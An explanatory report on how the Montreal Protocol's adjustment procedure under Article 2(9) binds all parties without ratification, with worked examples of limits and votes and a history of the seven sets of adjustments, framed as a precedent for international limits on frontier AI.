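# The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure as a precedent for controls on frontier AI

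## What is the Montreal Protocol, and in what ways can its rules be changed?

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) is an international treaty under which states phase out chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Its 198 parties are all the United Nations member states plus the Cook Islands, Niue, the Holy See, Palestine and the European Union. Most treaties can be changed only when governments ratify a new text. Under Article 2(9) of the Protocol, however, the parties can change the limits on a listed chemical through an "adjustment", a decision that binds all parties without ratification, including any that voted against it.

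### The ozone problem and the two treaties

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. About 90% of it lies in the stratosphere, more than 10 kilometres above the ground, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Twenty Questions and Answers About the Ozone Layer* (2006). There it absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and damages plants and animals. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once widely used in refrigerators, spray cans and plastic foam, are stable enough to reach the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light then splits them, freeing chlorine atoms that break down ozone. The chemists Frank Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed this mechanism in 1974. Halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, do similar damage by releasing bromine.

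Governments first acted jointly to protect the ozone layer on 22 March 1985, when they adopted the United Nations' *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985). It came into force on 22 September 1988, ninety days after the twentieth state had ratified it. Article 2 gave its parties a general duty to take "appropriate measures" against human activities that modify the ozone layer. Most of the other obligations in the United Nations Environment Programme's (UNEP) list of the Convention's articles concern research, co-operation and the exchange of information. The Convention did not cap the production of any chemical, but it allowed its parties to adopt protocols, which are separate treaties attached to it, and to amend them by a procedure fixed in advance.

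Later in 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jon Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published measurements of abnormally low ozone above Halley Bay in Antarctica. This "ozone hole" made the negotiations more urgent, and governments signed the Protocol in Montreal on 16 September 1987. It entered into force on 1 January 1989. Article 16 required at least eleven ratifications from states that together accounted for two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the controlled substances in 1986, so small consumers could not bring the Protocol into force on their own.

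Annex A, the first list of controlled substances, contained five CFCs and three halons. The parties have since added other chemicals, including carbon tetrachloride, methyl bromide and the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs). HCFCs are similar to CFCs but less damaging to the ozone layer, and industry adopted them as interim substitutes. The latest additions, the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), contain no chlorine and do not harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases.

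### What the limits count

Each limit applies to a country's total for a twelve-month period, with separate limits on production and consumption. Article 1 of the Protocol defines both terms. Production is the amount a country makes, minus what it destroys by approved technologies and what it uses up entirely as feedstock for other chemicals. Recycled material does not count. Consumption is production plus imports minus exports, so it measures supply. A refrigerator leak does not add to a country's consumption. The CFC inside an imported refrigerator does not count either, because the definition of a controlled substance excludes chemicals in manufactured products.

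Tonne for tonne, some chemicals destroy far more ozone than others, so the annexes give each ozone-depleting substance an ozone-depleting potential. This compares the damage from a given mass of the substance with the damage from the same mass of CFC-11, which has a potential of 1.0. HCFC-22 has a potential of 0.055 and halon-1301 has 10. To find its calculated level, a party multiplies the tonnes of each substance by its potential and adds up the results within each group of substances.

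Suppose that a country makes 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11, 500 tonnes of CFC-113 (potential 0.8) and 200 tonnes of CFC-115 (potential 0.6) in one year. It also imports 100 tonnes of CFC-12 (potential 1.0) and exports 300 tonnes of its CFC-113 to another party. All four belong to Group I of Annex A, and the sums are as follows:

- Production: (1,000 × 1.0) + (500 × 0.8) + (200 × 0.6) = 1,520
- Imports: 100 × 1.0 = 100
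- Exports: 300 × 0.8 = 240
- Consumption: 1,520 + 100 − 240 = 1,380

The limit applies to the group total, so the country can make more of one CFC if it makes less of another. Halons form a separate group, where 100 tonnes of halon-1301 would count as 1,000. For HFCs, parties use global warming potentials instead and express the totals in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

A typical limit is a percentage of the country's calculated level in a baseline year. If this country's consumption in 1986 had been 1,380, a limit of 25% would have allowed it 345. How strict the limit is depends on the percentage, the date from which it applies and the ozone-depleting potential of each chemical, and the parties can change all three by adjustment. For instance, raising the potential of CFC-113 from 0.8 to 0.9 would lift the consumption in the example from 1,380 to 1,400, even if the country made and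 imported no more than before.

### Two classes of party

The percentages that apply on a given day differ between two classes of state. A developing country qualifies for special treatment under Article 5 if its annual consumption of Annex A substances was below 0.3 kilograms per person when it joined, or at any time after that until 1 January 1999. If the country in the example was a developing country and consumed no halons, it would have met that test with a population above 4.6 million. States that qualify are called Article 5 parties, and the rest are non-Article 5 parties. Roughly three-quarters of the members are Article 5 parties, and they are a mixed group. A March 2014 list reproduced by the legal website FindLaw (2025) includes Argentina and Brazil as well as Afghanistan and Bangladesh.

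For the first chemicals, Article 5 parties could delay compliance by ten years. Later chemicals have their own schedules, which also give Article 5 parties more time. If an adjustment goes to a vote, it needs a two-thirds majority overall, as well as a majority of Article 5 parties and a majority of the other parties.

The Multilateral Fund pays the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance in Article 5 parties, meaning the extra expense of having to give up a controlled substance. Non-Article 5 parties finance the fund in shares based on the United Nations scale of assessments.

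### The ordinary rule of consent

A treaty binds only the states that have consented to it. The preamble to the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a general agreement on how treaties work that is separate from the 1985 ozone convention, lists free consent among the principles that states universally recognise. The same rule applies to changes to a treaty. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, a state that does not accept a change keeps its old obligations, even if every other party accepts it. Parties to the same treaty can therefore have different obligations.

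Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention (UNEP's text), a meeting of the parties can adopt an amendment to the Protocol by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails, but the vote only settles the wording. Each government must then ratify the amendment, which in many countries requires the legislature's approval. By default, an amendment enters into force ninety days after two-thirds of the parties have ratified it, and only among those parties. A party that ratifies later is bound ninety days after it does so.

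The parties used this route to add HFCs to the Protocol's controls. They adopted the Kigali Amendment in October 2016 under Article 9(4) of the Convention, according to the UK Government's official print, *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024). It needed only twenty ratifications to enter into force. Sweden supplied the twentieth in November 2017, and the new limits took effect on 1 January 2019. By the end of October 2024, 160 states and the European Union had ratified the amendment, but the other 37 parties were still not bound by the HFC limits.

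All parties eventually ratified the older amendments, but slowly. The parties adopted one in Beijing in 1999. By October 2013, 192 parties had ratified it, according to *Decisions adopted by the Twenty-Fifth Meeting of the Parties* (2013), and the parties urged the rest to follow. The *Status of Ratification* (2014) shows that all 197 parties at that time had ratified it by 4 December 2014, fifteen years after its adoption, even though the treaty had hardly any open opponents. Some of the delay may not reflect reluctance, since a small government with many treaties to process may simply not have reached this one.

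The parties saw the difficulty as early as their second meeting, in 1990. In UNEP's *Decision II/16*, they recommended a review of Article 9 "with a view to expediting the amendment procedure for protocols", but the article still requires amendments to be ratified.

### Adjustments and ordinary decisions

An adjustment departs from the ordinary rule because it binds parties that have not accepted that particular change. They consented in advance by ratifying the Protocol, since Article 2(9) lets the parties revise the numbers later. Whether this consent justifies binding a state that objects is a harder question, but under the treaty the new limit replaces the old one. The third edition of the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* prints the adjustments that the parties agreed in Copenhagen in 1992 in place of the original wording, which it omits.

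The 2018 adjustment concerning HCFCs, for example, did not need ratification by any party to take effect. The parties adopted it in Quito on 9 November 2018, and the Secretary-General, who acts as Depositary (the official who keeps the treaty and notifies the parties of changes), circulated it on 21 December. According to that notice, the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018), it would enter into force on 21 June 2019.

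The Quito adjustment loosened the rules. HCFC limits were due to reach zero in 2020 for non-Article 5 parties and in 2030 for Article 5 parties, with a small allowance afterwards for servicing existing refrigerators and air conditioners. The parties widened that allowance to cover solvents for making rocket engines, medical aerosols for treating burns, and the servicing of existing fire-protection equipment. Parties can therefore use Article 2(9) to loosen limits as well as tighten them, although it is known mainly for cuts.

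Adjustments can change more than percentages and dates. In 1997 the parties used one to add a new baseline to Article 5. *Adjustments Agreed at the Ninth Meeting of the Parties* specifies which years' production developing countries must use to calculate their limits on Annex A chemicals. But an adjustment cannot add a chemical to the lists. Under Article 2(10) of the Protocol, that requires an amendment, which states must ratify. A state that has never ratified the Kigali Amendment therefore seems to have no HFC limit that an adjustment could tighten.

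The third way to change the rules is by ordinary decision. The Meeting of the Parties (MOP), the yearly assembly of the member states, takes many decisions that are neither adjustments nor amendments, and some of them change what a party may do. For example, non-Article 5 parties had to cut their CFC consumption to zero from 1996, but Article 2A(4) exempted whatever amount the parties "decide to permit" for uses they agree are essential. The parties used this power to permit CFCs for asthma inhalers, because no acceptable substitute was available at first. These decisions let governments lawfully allow some CFC production that the zero limit would otherwise have banned, without changing the treaty text.

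The legal force of an ordinary decision depends on the treaty article that authorizes it. An essential-use exemption has legal effect because the article setting the limit allows for exemptions. UNEP's *Decision XXXVI/22*, on the Protocol's finances, is administrative. The 2013 appeal to ratify the Beijing Amendment did not oblige any party to ratify it. An adjustment can also expand what the parties can do by ordinary decision. The Quito adjustment, for example, added a sentence that lets them permit essential uses of HCFCs, which they can now do by ordinary decision.

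| Route | What it can change | Whom it binds | Ratification needed? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment | Limits, timetables and potentials for substances already listed | Every party | No | Quito, 2018: further permitted uses of HCFCs |
| Amendment | The treaty itself, including the list of substances | Only parties that ratify it | Yes | Kigali, 2016: limits on HFCs |
| Ordinary decision | Matters that the Protocol leaves to the MOP, such as exemptions and budgets | Depends on the article behind it; some decisions only urge or recommend | No | Essential-use exemptions for CFCs in inhalers |

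Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, changes within months, but it took fifteen years for every party to ratify the Beijing Amendment. If states agree on limits for these models, they may need to change those limits sooner than ratification allows.

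## How does an adjustment come to bind every party?

Article 2(9) of the Protocol sets out a fixed procedure in four short subparagraphs, (a) to (d) (current text, UNEP's *Article 2*). Experts report, a proposal circulates for at least six months, the Meeting of the Parties (MOP) adopts it, and the Depositary notifies every government. Six months after that notice, unless the parties have chosen another date, the new limit binds every party, including those that opposed it.

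### Assessment and proposal

Under subparagraph (a), the parties can adjust ozone-depleting potentials, global warming potentials, and the "scope, amount and timing" of limits on production and consumption. They must base any change on the assessments that Article 6 requires. According to UNEP's *Article 6*, the parties must assess the control measures at least every four years, beginning in 1990, using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each assessment, they must convene panels of experts, which then have a year to report through the Secretariat, the Protocol's permanent office.

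The experts report to the parties, who make the assessment themselves. An assessment is a legal precondition for any adjustment, but neither article obliges the parties to adopt what the panels suggest. The parties do not need a new assessment for each adjustment, so one round of reports can support several. Neither article names anyone to check whether an adjustment follows from the evidence. The 1995 adjustments, reproduced in the United Nations' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995), open with a statement that the parties are acting on the basis of the assessments, but include no explanation of how the assessments led to the numbers.

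According to *Assessment Panels*, a page on the history of the ozone treaties, four panels carried out the first round of assessments, covering science, environmental effects, technology and economics. Under their terms of reference, which UNEP publishes, the Secretariat was to send governments a consolidated report at least eight months before the second Meeting of the Parties in June 1990. Proposals for adjustments had to circulate six months before the same meeting. If the Secretariat sent the report at its deadline, governments had about two months to turn the findings into proposals.

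Subparagraph (b) requires that six-month notice, which gives governments time to consult their industries and legislatures and prevents a group of parties from surprising a meeting with a new limit. The notice rule covers the proposal but not the final wording. The subparagraph does not say how far the parties may depart from a proposal during negotiations, so the final adjustment may differ from the version a government studied.

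### Consensus and the last-resort vote

Under subparagraph (c), the parties must "make every effort to reach agreement by consensus". In treaty practice, consensus usually means that no party formally objects, so a government with doubts can let a decision through without voting for it. The parties may vote only "as a last resort", once they have exhausted all efforts at consensus. The text contains no rule on how long they must keep trying or who decides that they have tried enough, which in effect leaves the judgement to the meeting.

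To pass a vote, a proposal needs the support of two-thirds of all parties "present and voting" and more than half of those in each group. For votes on amendments, the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer defines "present and voting" as present and casting a yes or no vote. If it means the same for adjustments, an abstention counts for neither side. The parties do not appear to have put an adjustment to such a vote, but a delegation can still negotiate with the number of allies it would need in mind.

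Once the parties have adopted an adjustment, subparagraph (d) makes it binding on all of them, with no period in which an objector can opt out. A party that cannot accept an adjustment has to comply or withdraw from the Protocol. The negotiators could have provided an opt-out, as they did elsewhere in the original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. Article 4 required the parties to draw up a list of products containing controlled substances and to ban imports of those products from non-parties, but the ban applied only to "Parties that have not objected" to the list.

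### The Vienna adjustments of 1995

The seventh MOP, held in Vienna from 5 to 7 December 1995, adopted adjustments to the rules on several groups of chemicals. The first date in the table below follows from the six-month rule, and the rest come from the United Nations notice and the adjustments attached to it.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 June 1995 | Last day for the Secretariat to circulate proposals |
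| 7 December 1995 | The parties adopt the adjustments |
| 5 February 1996 | The Secretary-General, as Depositary, notifies all parties |
| 5 August 1996 | Most of the adjustments enter into force |
| 1 January 1997 | The new ozone-depleting potential of methyl bromide takes effect |
| 1 January 2001 | Date set in Vienna for the first methyl bromide cut in non-Article 5 parties, to 75% of the 1991 level (the parties later brought it forward) |

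The procedure therefore took at least fourteen months from when the proposals were circulated to when most of the adjustments entered into force. From August 1996, the Vienna timetable committed governments to the methyl bromide cut, but it gave them more than four years to prepare before the cut took effect. In the end they had less than two and a half years, because in 1997 the parties used another adjustment to bring the cut forward to January 1999.

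The six-month period runs from the Depositary's notice, not from the vote, so a slow notice delays the adjustment's entry into force by the same number of days. Article 2(9) requires the Depositary to notify the parties "forthwith", but the notice took 60 days in 1995–96 and 42 days in 2018. The delay seems to have been longer after the Copenhagen meeting of November 1992. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol* (1993) gives 22 September 1993 as the date those adjustments entered into force. If the usual six months applied, the notice went out in late March, almost four months after the meeting.

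Subparagraph (d) also lets the parties choose a different date, and in Vienna they did so for one change. Annex E of the Protocol contains a single chemical, methyl bromide, which farmers use to fumigate soil against pests. According to the Depositary's notice, "the adjustment to Annex E" would enter into force on 1 January 1997. UNEP's *Decision VII/3* shows that this date applied only to the change in the chemical's ozone-depleting potential, which is in the decision's second paragraph. The first paragraph adopts the timetable of cuts and gives no special date, so the ordinary six-month period applied.

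The parties lowered that potential from 0.7 to 0.6. The decision does not explain the delay, but the Protocol's limits on methyl bromide apply to calendar years, and a change in August would have split one year's accounts between two values. Suppose that a country used 1,000 tonnes in 1991 and that its limit is 75% of that level:

- With the old potential, its baseline is 700 and its limit is 525, which allows 525 ÷ 0.7 = 750 tonnes.
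- With the new potential, its baseline is 600 and its limit is 450, which allows 450 ÷ 0.6 = 750 tonnes.
- With the old potential for the baseline and the new one for current use, the limit allows 525 ÷ 0.6 = 875 tonnes.

The change did not affect the permitted tonnage as long as a country used the same value throughout. A country that mixed the old and new values could use 125 tonnes more.

The Vienna adjustments bound every party but gave them different duties. Article 5 parties kept the right to comply ten years late, with the ten years counted from the 1990 timetable rather than the tighter one adopted in 1992. For the CFCs in Annex B, the 1990 timetable reached zero in 2000 and the 1992 timetable in 1996, so Article 5 parties had until 2010 to stop consuming them rather than 2006. The adjustments also set the first HCFC dates for Article 5 parties, with a freeze from 2016 and a limit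 of zero from 2040.

### Who could block under the 1987 rule

The three-part majority was added to the treaty later. Under the 1987 text, an adjustment needed two-thirds of the parties present and voting, and these had to represent at least half of "the total consumption of the controlled substances of the Parties". A proposal with enough votes could therefore still fail if the parties in favour accounted for too little consumption.

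Large consumers had a further advantage because the two tests covered different parties. The two-thirds test counted only parties that voted, while the consumption test, on its plain wording, included the consumption of all parties, even those that abstained or did not attend. If three countries accounted for 55% of consumption, they could defeat an adjustment without attending the meeting, because all the others together would represent only 45%. Fifty-four parties were represented at the London meeting of June 1990, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. If all 54 had voted, 19 small consumers could have blocked a proposal, but so could a few large ones that together accounted for more than half of consumption. Industrialised states held most of this share, since a country qualified for Article 5 only if it consumed little per person.

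The 1987 text used consumption differently to protect one cut that the parties had already agreed. Article 2(4) required CFC consumption to fall to 50% of the 1986 level from July 1998 unless the parties voted to cancel the cut by a two-thirds majority representing at least two-thirds of total consumption. A UNEP draft had required only half. Under the final rule, parties with just over a third of consumption could save the cut, even if every other party wanted to drop it. The 1990 adjustments ended this special vote by replacing Article 2(4) with a new timetable.

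### The double majority after 1990

At the London meeting the parties also agreed to change the general voting rule. The new wording, in UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)*, deleted the consumption test and required separate majorities of Article 5 parties and of all other parties.

| | 1987 rule | Rule since the London Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First test | Two-thirds of the parties voting | Two-thirds of the parties voting |
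| Second test | Parties in favour represent at least half of total consumption | A majority of the Article 5 parties voting and a majority of the others voting |
| Who can block | More than a third of the parties voting, or parties with more than half of consumption | More than a third of the parties voting, or half of the voters in either group |

A party's share of the market no longer counts in the vote. The largest producer of a chemical has one vote, the same as a small island state that imports a few tonnes a year. In exchange, each of the two groups can block a proposal that most of its members oppose.

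Article 2(9) allows adjustments only to ozone-depleting potentials and to limits on production and consumption, so the new voting rule needed ratification. It entered into force on 10 August 1992, but only 65 parties had ratified it by 31 July 1993. The Ozone Secretariat printed both versions of the rule in its handbook, with the old one in square brackets. If the Copenhagen meeting, held during this period, had needed to vote on its adjustments, it would have had to decide how to count the votes, because some parties had accepted the new rule and others were still under the old one.

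### A worked vote

Suppose 180 parties vote on an adjustment, 135 of them Article 5 parties and 45 not, which is close to the real balance of membership. The proposal needs at least 120 votes overall, including at least 68 from Article 5 parties and at least 23 from the others.

If all 135 Article 5 parties vote yes but only 22 of the other 45 do, the proposal fails with 157 of 180 votes (87%) in favour, because 22 is not a majority of 45. It would pass if one of the 23 parties voting no switched to yes.

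Abstentions could also change the result. If one of the 23 abstained, the non-Article 5 parties would split 22 to 22 and the proposal would still fail. If two abstained, the split would be 22 to 21 and the proposal would pass with the same 157 votes. A government that dislikes an adjustment but does not want the blame for defeating it can therefore help it pass by abstaining.

With these numbers, the group majorities benefit only the non-Article 5 parties. Article 5 parties would need 68 no votes to defeat a proposal within their own group, but 61 no votes from any parties are enough to defeat it under the two-thirds rule, because they leave at most 119 in favour. The separate Article 5 majority would make a difference only if Article 5 parties were less than two-thirds of those voting, and here they are three-quarters.

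The non-Article 5 parties can block with 23 votes, about 13% of the total. The European Union's 27 member states are all non-Article 5 parties, so they could defeat the proposal alone by voting together. Under the 1987 rule, the 157 votes in favour would have met the two-thirds test, and the outcome would have depended on those parties' share of consumption. If the 23 opponents were small consumers, the adjustment would have passed.

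### New chemicals and parties outside an amendment

Controlling a new chemical requires an amendment under Article 2(10), however large the majority in favour. The 1987 text was less clear. It referred to the amendment procedure in the Vienna Convention, but subparagraph 2(10)(b) added that such a decision "shall become effective" once two-thirds of the parties voting had accepted it. This could be read as allowing a vote alone to put a new chemical under control. The London Amendment deleted the subparagraph, which was the best argument for that reading.

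Once an amendment has added a chemical, the parties can adjust the limits on it, but it is less clear whether the adjustment binds parties that never ratified the amendment. Article 2(9) makes adjustments binding on "all Parties", without exception, and official documents have repeated the phrase. The 1993 handbook applied it to the Copenhagen adjustments, some of which covered chemicals added by the London Amendment, which many parties had not yet accepted. In 1996 the Depositary gave notice that the Vienna adjustments, which also covered chemicals added by amendment, would enter into force "for all Parties".

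The structure of the treaty supports a narrower reading, in which an adjustment binds only the parties that have accepted the article it changes. An adjustment replaces a number or a date in an existing article, so it has nothing to change for a party that has not ratified the amendment containing that article. Article 4(9), which the London Amendment added, also assumes that a party to the Protocol can be outside the controls on a particular substance. For trade, it treats a state that "has not agreed to be bound" by those controls as a non-party for that substance. This provision would have little use if an adjustment could impose the controls anyway. The narrower reading is also closer to the ordinary rule that a treaty binds a state only with its consent, and is probably the better one.

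The 2007 decision on HCFCs shows the practical difference. Decision XIX/6, listed in UNEP's *Adjustments*, brought the final phase-out date for Article 5 parties forward from 2040 to 2030. The Copenhagen Amendment of 1992 had added limits on HCFC consumption to the treaty, and the Beijing Amendment of 1999 had added limits on production. On the narrower reading, a party that by 2007 had ratified only the Copenhagen Amendment had to cut its consumption on the faster timetable, but the Protocol did not limit its production, and a party that had ratified neither amendment had no HCFC limits. The question stopped mattering for HCFCs in 2014, when the last party ratified the Beijing Amendment.

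States can still stay outside the HFC limits, which did not yet bind every party in late 2024. A state that ratified the Kigali Amendment after an adjustment would presumably take on the adjusted limits, including any changes that other parties had made without it. Under the Kigali text published by the UK Government, a state can ratify the amendment only if it has ratified the Beijing Amendment or does so at the same time. Staying out will become harder from 1 January 2033, when parties to the Kigali Amendment must stop trading in HFCs with states outside it.

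Article 2(11) allows any party to take stricter measures than the Protocol requires, so a government that fails to win support for a tighter limit through adjustment can still impose that limit at home.

### Changes in the Kigali Amendment

The Kigali Amendment added one item, global warming potentials, to the list of things that the parties can adjust. As with ozone-depleting potentials, a new value for one chemical can tighten or loosen a country's limit without changing the percentage.

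As a simplified example, suppose a country's baseline consisted of 1,000 tonnes of HFC-134a, which has a global warming potential of 1,430. Its baseline is 1,430,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and a limit of 60% allows 858,000. If the country has since switched entirely to HFC-32, with a potential of 675, it can use 858,000 ÷ 675, or about 1,271 tonnes. If the parties raised the listed potential of HFC-32 to 750, it could use only 1,144 tonnes.

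Some governments wanted to prevent a majority from changing global warming potentials. UNEP's *Updated consolidation of the amendment proposals* (2016) sets out the four drafts under consideration before the Kigali meeting. Canada, Mexico and the United States had jointly submitted one, and India had submitted another. Both kept the last-resort vote for other adjustments but would have let the parties change global warming potentials "by consensus only", so a single objector could have blocked a new value. The drafts from the European Union and from a group of eight mostly small island states contained no such restriction.

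The final amendment also left it out. It does not change subparagraph (c), so the double majority applies to global warming potentials as it does to any other adjustment. The rule also covers chemicals that have no listed potential yet, including many of the less common HCFCs in the revised Annex C. The parties count these potentials as zero until they supply a figure by adjustment.

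## What have adjustments achieved, and has the majority vote ever been used?

The parties have adopted seven sets of adjustments, the first in 1990 and the latest in 2018. These turned a 50% cut in the main CFCs into a ban and brought forward the phase-outs of methyl bromide and HCFCs. Adjustments took effect about eight months after adoption on average, compared with about two years for amendments. As far as the record shows, the parties have never put an adjustment to a vote.

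### Seven adjustments and five amendments

The delays below run from the last day of each meeting. ChemRadar's *United Nations Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018) lists the meetings that changed the Protocol, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Amendments* lists those that adopted amendments.

| Adjustments | Adopted | In force | Delay | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
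| London | 29 June 1990 | 7 March 1991 | 251 days | CFCs and halons fall to zero in 2000 |
| Copenhagen | 25 November 1992 | 22 September 1993 | 301 days | Zero moves to 1996 for CFCs and 1994 for halons |
| Vienna | 7 December 1995 | 5 August 1996 | 242 days | Methyl bromide falls to zero in 2010; first HCFC dates for Article 5 parties |
| Montreal | 17 September 1997 | 5 June 1998 | 261 days | Zero for methyl bromide moves to 2005, and to 2015 for Article 5 parties |
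| Beijing | 3 December 1999 | 28 July 2000 | 238 days | End dates for extra production meant for Article 5 parties |
| Montreal | 21 September 2007 | 14 May 2008 | 236 days | HCFC phase-out in Article 5 parties moves from 2040 to 2030 |
| Quito | 9 November 2018 | 21 June 2019 | 224 days | More permitted uses of HCFCs |

| Amendment | Adopted | In force | Delay | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
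| London | 29 June 1990 | 10 August 1992 | 773 days | Ten more CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform |
| Copenhagen | 25 November 1992 | 14 June 1994 | 566 days | HCFCs and methyl bromide |
| Montreal | 17 September 1997 | 10 November 1999 | 784 days | Licences for trade in controlled substances |
| Beijing | 3 December 1999 | 25 February 2002 | 815 days | Bromochloromethane; limits on HCFC production |
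| Kigali | 15 October 2016 | 1 January 2019 | 808 days | HFCs |

Adjustments took effect after an average of 250 days and amendments after an average of 749, three times as long. Four meetings adopted both, and each time the amendment took effect later than the adjustments, by 17 months for London, 9 for Copenhagen, 17 for Montreal and 19 for Beijing. The United Nations announced both of the Montreal changes in a single notice dated 5 December 1997. The adjustments took effect once six months had passed, but the amendment needed twenty ratifications and did not take effect until November 1999.

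A heading above one printed copy of that notice describes the 1997 adjustments as "not in force for the United States". Neither the notice nor Article 2(9) contains such an exception, so the heading is weak evidence that an adjustment can leave a party out.

The averages understate the difference, because an amendment that enters into force binds only the parties that have ratified it. The entry for the *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, gives the date on which the London Amendment took effect for each party. Canada ratified it on 5 July 1990, six days after the meeting, but the amendment needed more ratifications and did not take effect until 10 August 1992, when it bound twenty states and what is now the European Union. It took effect for India in September 1992, Poland in December 1996,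 Iran in November 1997 and Angola in September 2011, though some of the later parties had also joined the Protocol itself late. The London adjustments had bound every party since March 1991.

### The main CFCs, from a 50% cut to a ban

The five CFCs in the original treaty are the clearest example of what adjustments can do, because the parties never needed an amendment to tighten the limits on them. The table gives the consumption limit for non-Article 5 parties, as a percentage of the 1986 level, under the 1987 text and under each of the two adjustments that tightened it.

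| Year | 1987 text | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 100, then 80 from July | 100 | 100 |
| 1994 | 80 | 100 | 25 |
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| 1998 | 80, then 50 from July | 15 | 0 |
| 1999 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| 2000 onwards | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that a country consumed 100 units in 1986 and used its full limit every year from 1993 to 2004:

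- 1987 text: (0.5 × 100) + (5 × 80) + (6.5 × 50) = 775
- London: (2 × 100) + (2 × 50) + (3 × 15) = 345
- Copenhagen: 100 + (2 × 25) = 150

The two adjustments together cut this country's CFC allowance under the original treaty by about four-fifths over those twelve years. The gap between the original and adjusted totals would have kept growing by 50 units a year, since the 1987 text had no end date. This calculation covers what the treaty allowed rather than what the country used. Some countries would have cut faster than the law required, so the adjustments made less difference to them.

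The London adjustments allowed more CFCs in 1994 than the original text did, because they dropped the 20% cut due in mid-1993. They also committed the parties, according to the United Nations text, to review the situation in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule". The parties did so in Copenhagen that November.

The Copenhagen adjustments entered into force on 22 September 1993, 101 days before the 25% limit on CFCs and the ban on halons began to apply on 1 January 1994. The amendment adopted at the same meeting took effect only in June 1994. If the parties had used that amendment to change the CFC and halon dates, the changes would have taken effect more than five months too late and would have bound only the states that had ratified it.

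These timetables still allowed some production after their limits reached zero. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) shows that factories in non-Article 5 parties could still make up to 15% of their country's 1986 level after 1996 to meet the "basic domestic needs" of Article 5 parties, which had later deadlines. The 1999 adjustments set an end date for this allowance. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Ozone Timeline*, all parties had phased out CFCs, halons and carbon tetrachloride by 2010.

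### Methyl bromide and the exemption that remains

The parties changed the methyl bromide timetable twice in less than two years. Under the Vienna adjustments of 1995, non-Article 5 parties had to cut consumption to 75% of the 1991 level in 2001, 50% in 2005 and zero in 2010. Under the Montreal adjustments of 1997, the limits were 75% in 1999, 50% in 2001, 30% in 2003 and zero in 2005. A country with a baseline of 100 units could have consumed 750 units from 1999 through 2009 under the Vienna timetable, but only 310 under the Montreal one.

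Neither timetable covers methyl bromide used for quarantine and pre-shipment treatment, which kills pests in goods such as grain and timber before they cross a border. No adjustment has closed this exemption. In July 2026 the Protocol's expert committee on methyl bromide reported that the world had phased out 62,000 tonnes of it, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Parties* (2026), a report on the talks that prepare each MOP. But atmospheric concentrations had stopped falling because the exempt uses continued. New Zealand and China had sharply reduced their consumption over the previous decade, while India and Pakistan had increased theirs considerably.

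### The HCFC acceleration of 2007

Until 2007, Article 5 parties had almost no reason to restrain their use of HCFCs. The Vienna timetable, set out in the United Nations notice of 1996, put no limit on them before 2016. From then until 2039, it would have capped each country's consumption at its 2015 level. A country that increased its consumption quickly before 2015 would therefore have had a higher cap for 24 years.

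Nine parties proposed faster timetables for the September 2007 meeting in Montreal. Argentina, Brazil, Mauritania, Mauritius and Micronesia are Article 5 parties; Iceland, Norway, Switzerland and the United States are not. So the pressure for tighter limits on developing countries came partly from developing countries. The resulting adjustment changed both the dates and the baseline:

| Period | Vienna timetable (1995) | Montreal timetable (2007) |
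|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | No limit | 100% of the 2009–2010 average |
| 2015 | No limit | 90% |
| 2016–2019 | 100% of the 2015 level | 90% |
| 2020–2024 | 100% | 65% |
| 2025–2029 | 100% | 32.5% |
| 2030–2039 | 100% | 2.5% a year on average, for servicing |
| 2040 onwards | 0 | 0 |

If a country's annual consumption was 100 units in both 2009–2010 and 2015, the old timetable allowed it 2,400 units from 2016 to 2039. The new one allows (4 × 90) + (5 × 65) + (5 × 32.5) + (10 × 2.5) = 872.5 units, or 64% less. If consumption had grown to 150 units by 2015, the old timetable would have allowed 3,600 units, and the reduction would be 76%. The earlier baseline therefore mattered in a growing economy, as well as the earlier end date.

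In return, Article 5 parties got money from the Multilateral Fund, which the parties agreed would be "stable and sufficient" to cover the faster schedule. Non-Article 5 parties also accepted a slightly tighter limit, a cut of 75% instead of 65% starting in 2010. The small allowance after 2030 let Article 5 parties use existing refrigerators and air conditioners until the end of their lives. The two sides still argue about the funding. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that in July 2026 donor countries wanted cost estimates based on actual consumption, while many Article 5 parties wanted the estimates to cover every aspect of compliance.

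HCFCs warm the climate as well as depleting ozone. In 2007, UNEP estimated that the faster phase-out could avoid roughly 20 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent over several decades, depending on what replaced the HCFCs. The choice of replacement proved important because many manufacturers switched to HFCs, which also warm the climate and which the Protocol did not limit at the time. The adjustment therefore protected the ozone layer partly by increasing the use of other greenhouse gases.

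According to the Ozone Secretariat, Article 5 parties froze HCFC production and consumption in 2013 and cut it by 10% in 2015. In July 2025 delegates reconsidered the 2.5% servicing allowance and decided not to change it. In November 2025 the parties suspended North Korea's right to trade in HCFCs with other parties, the first time they had imposed that penalty.

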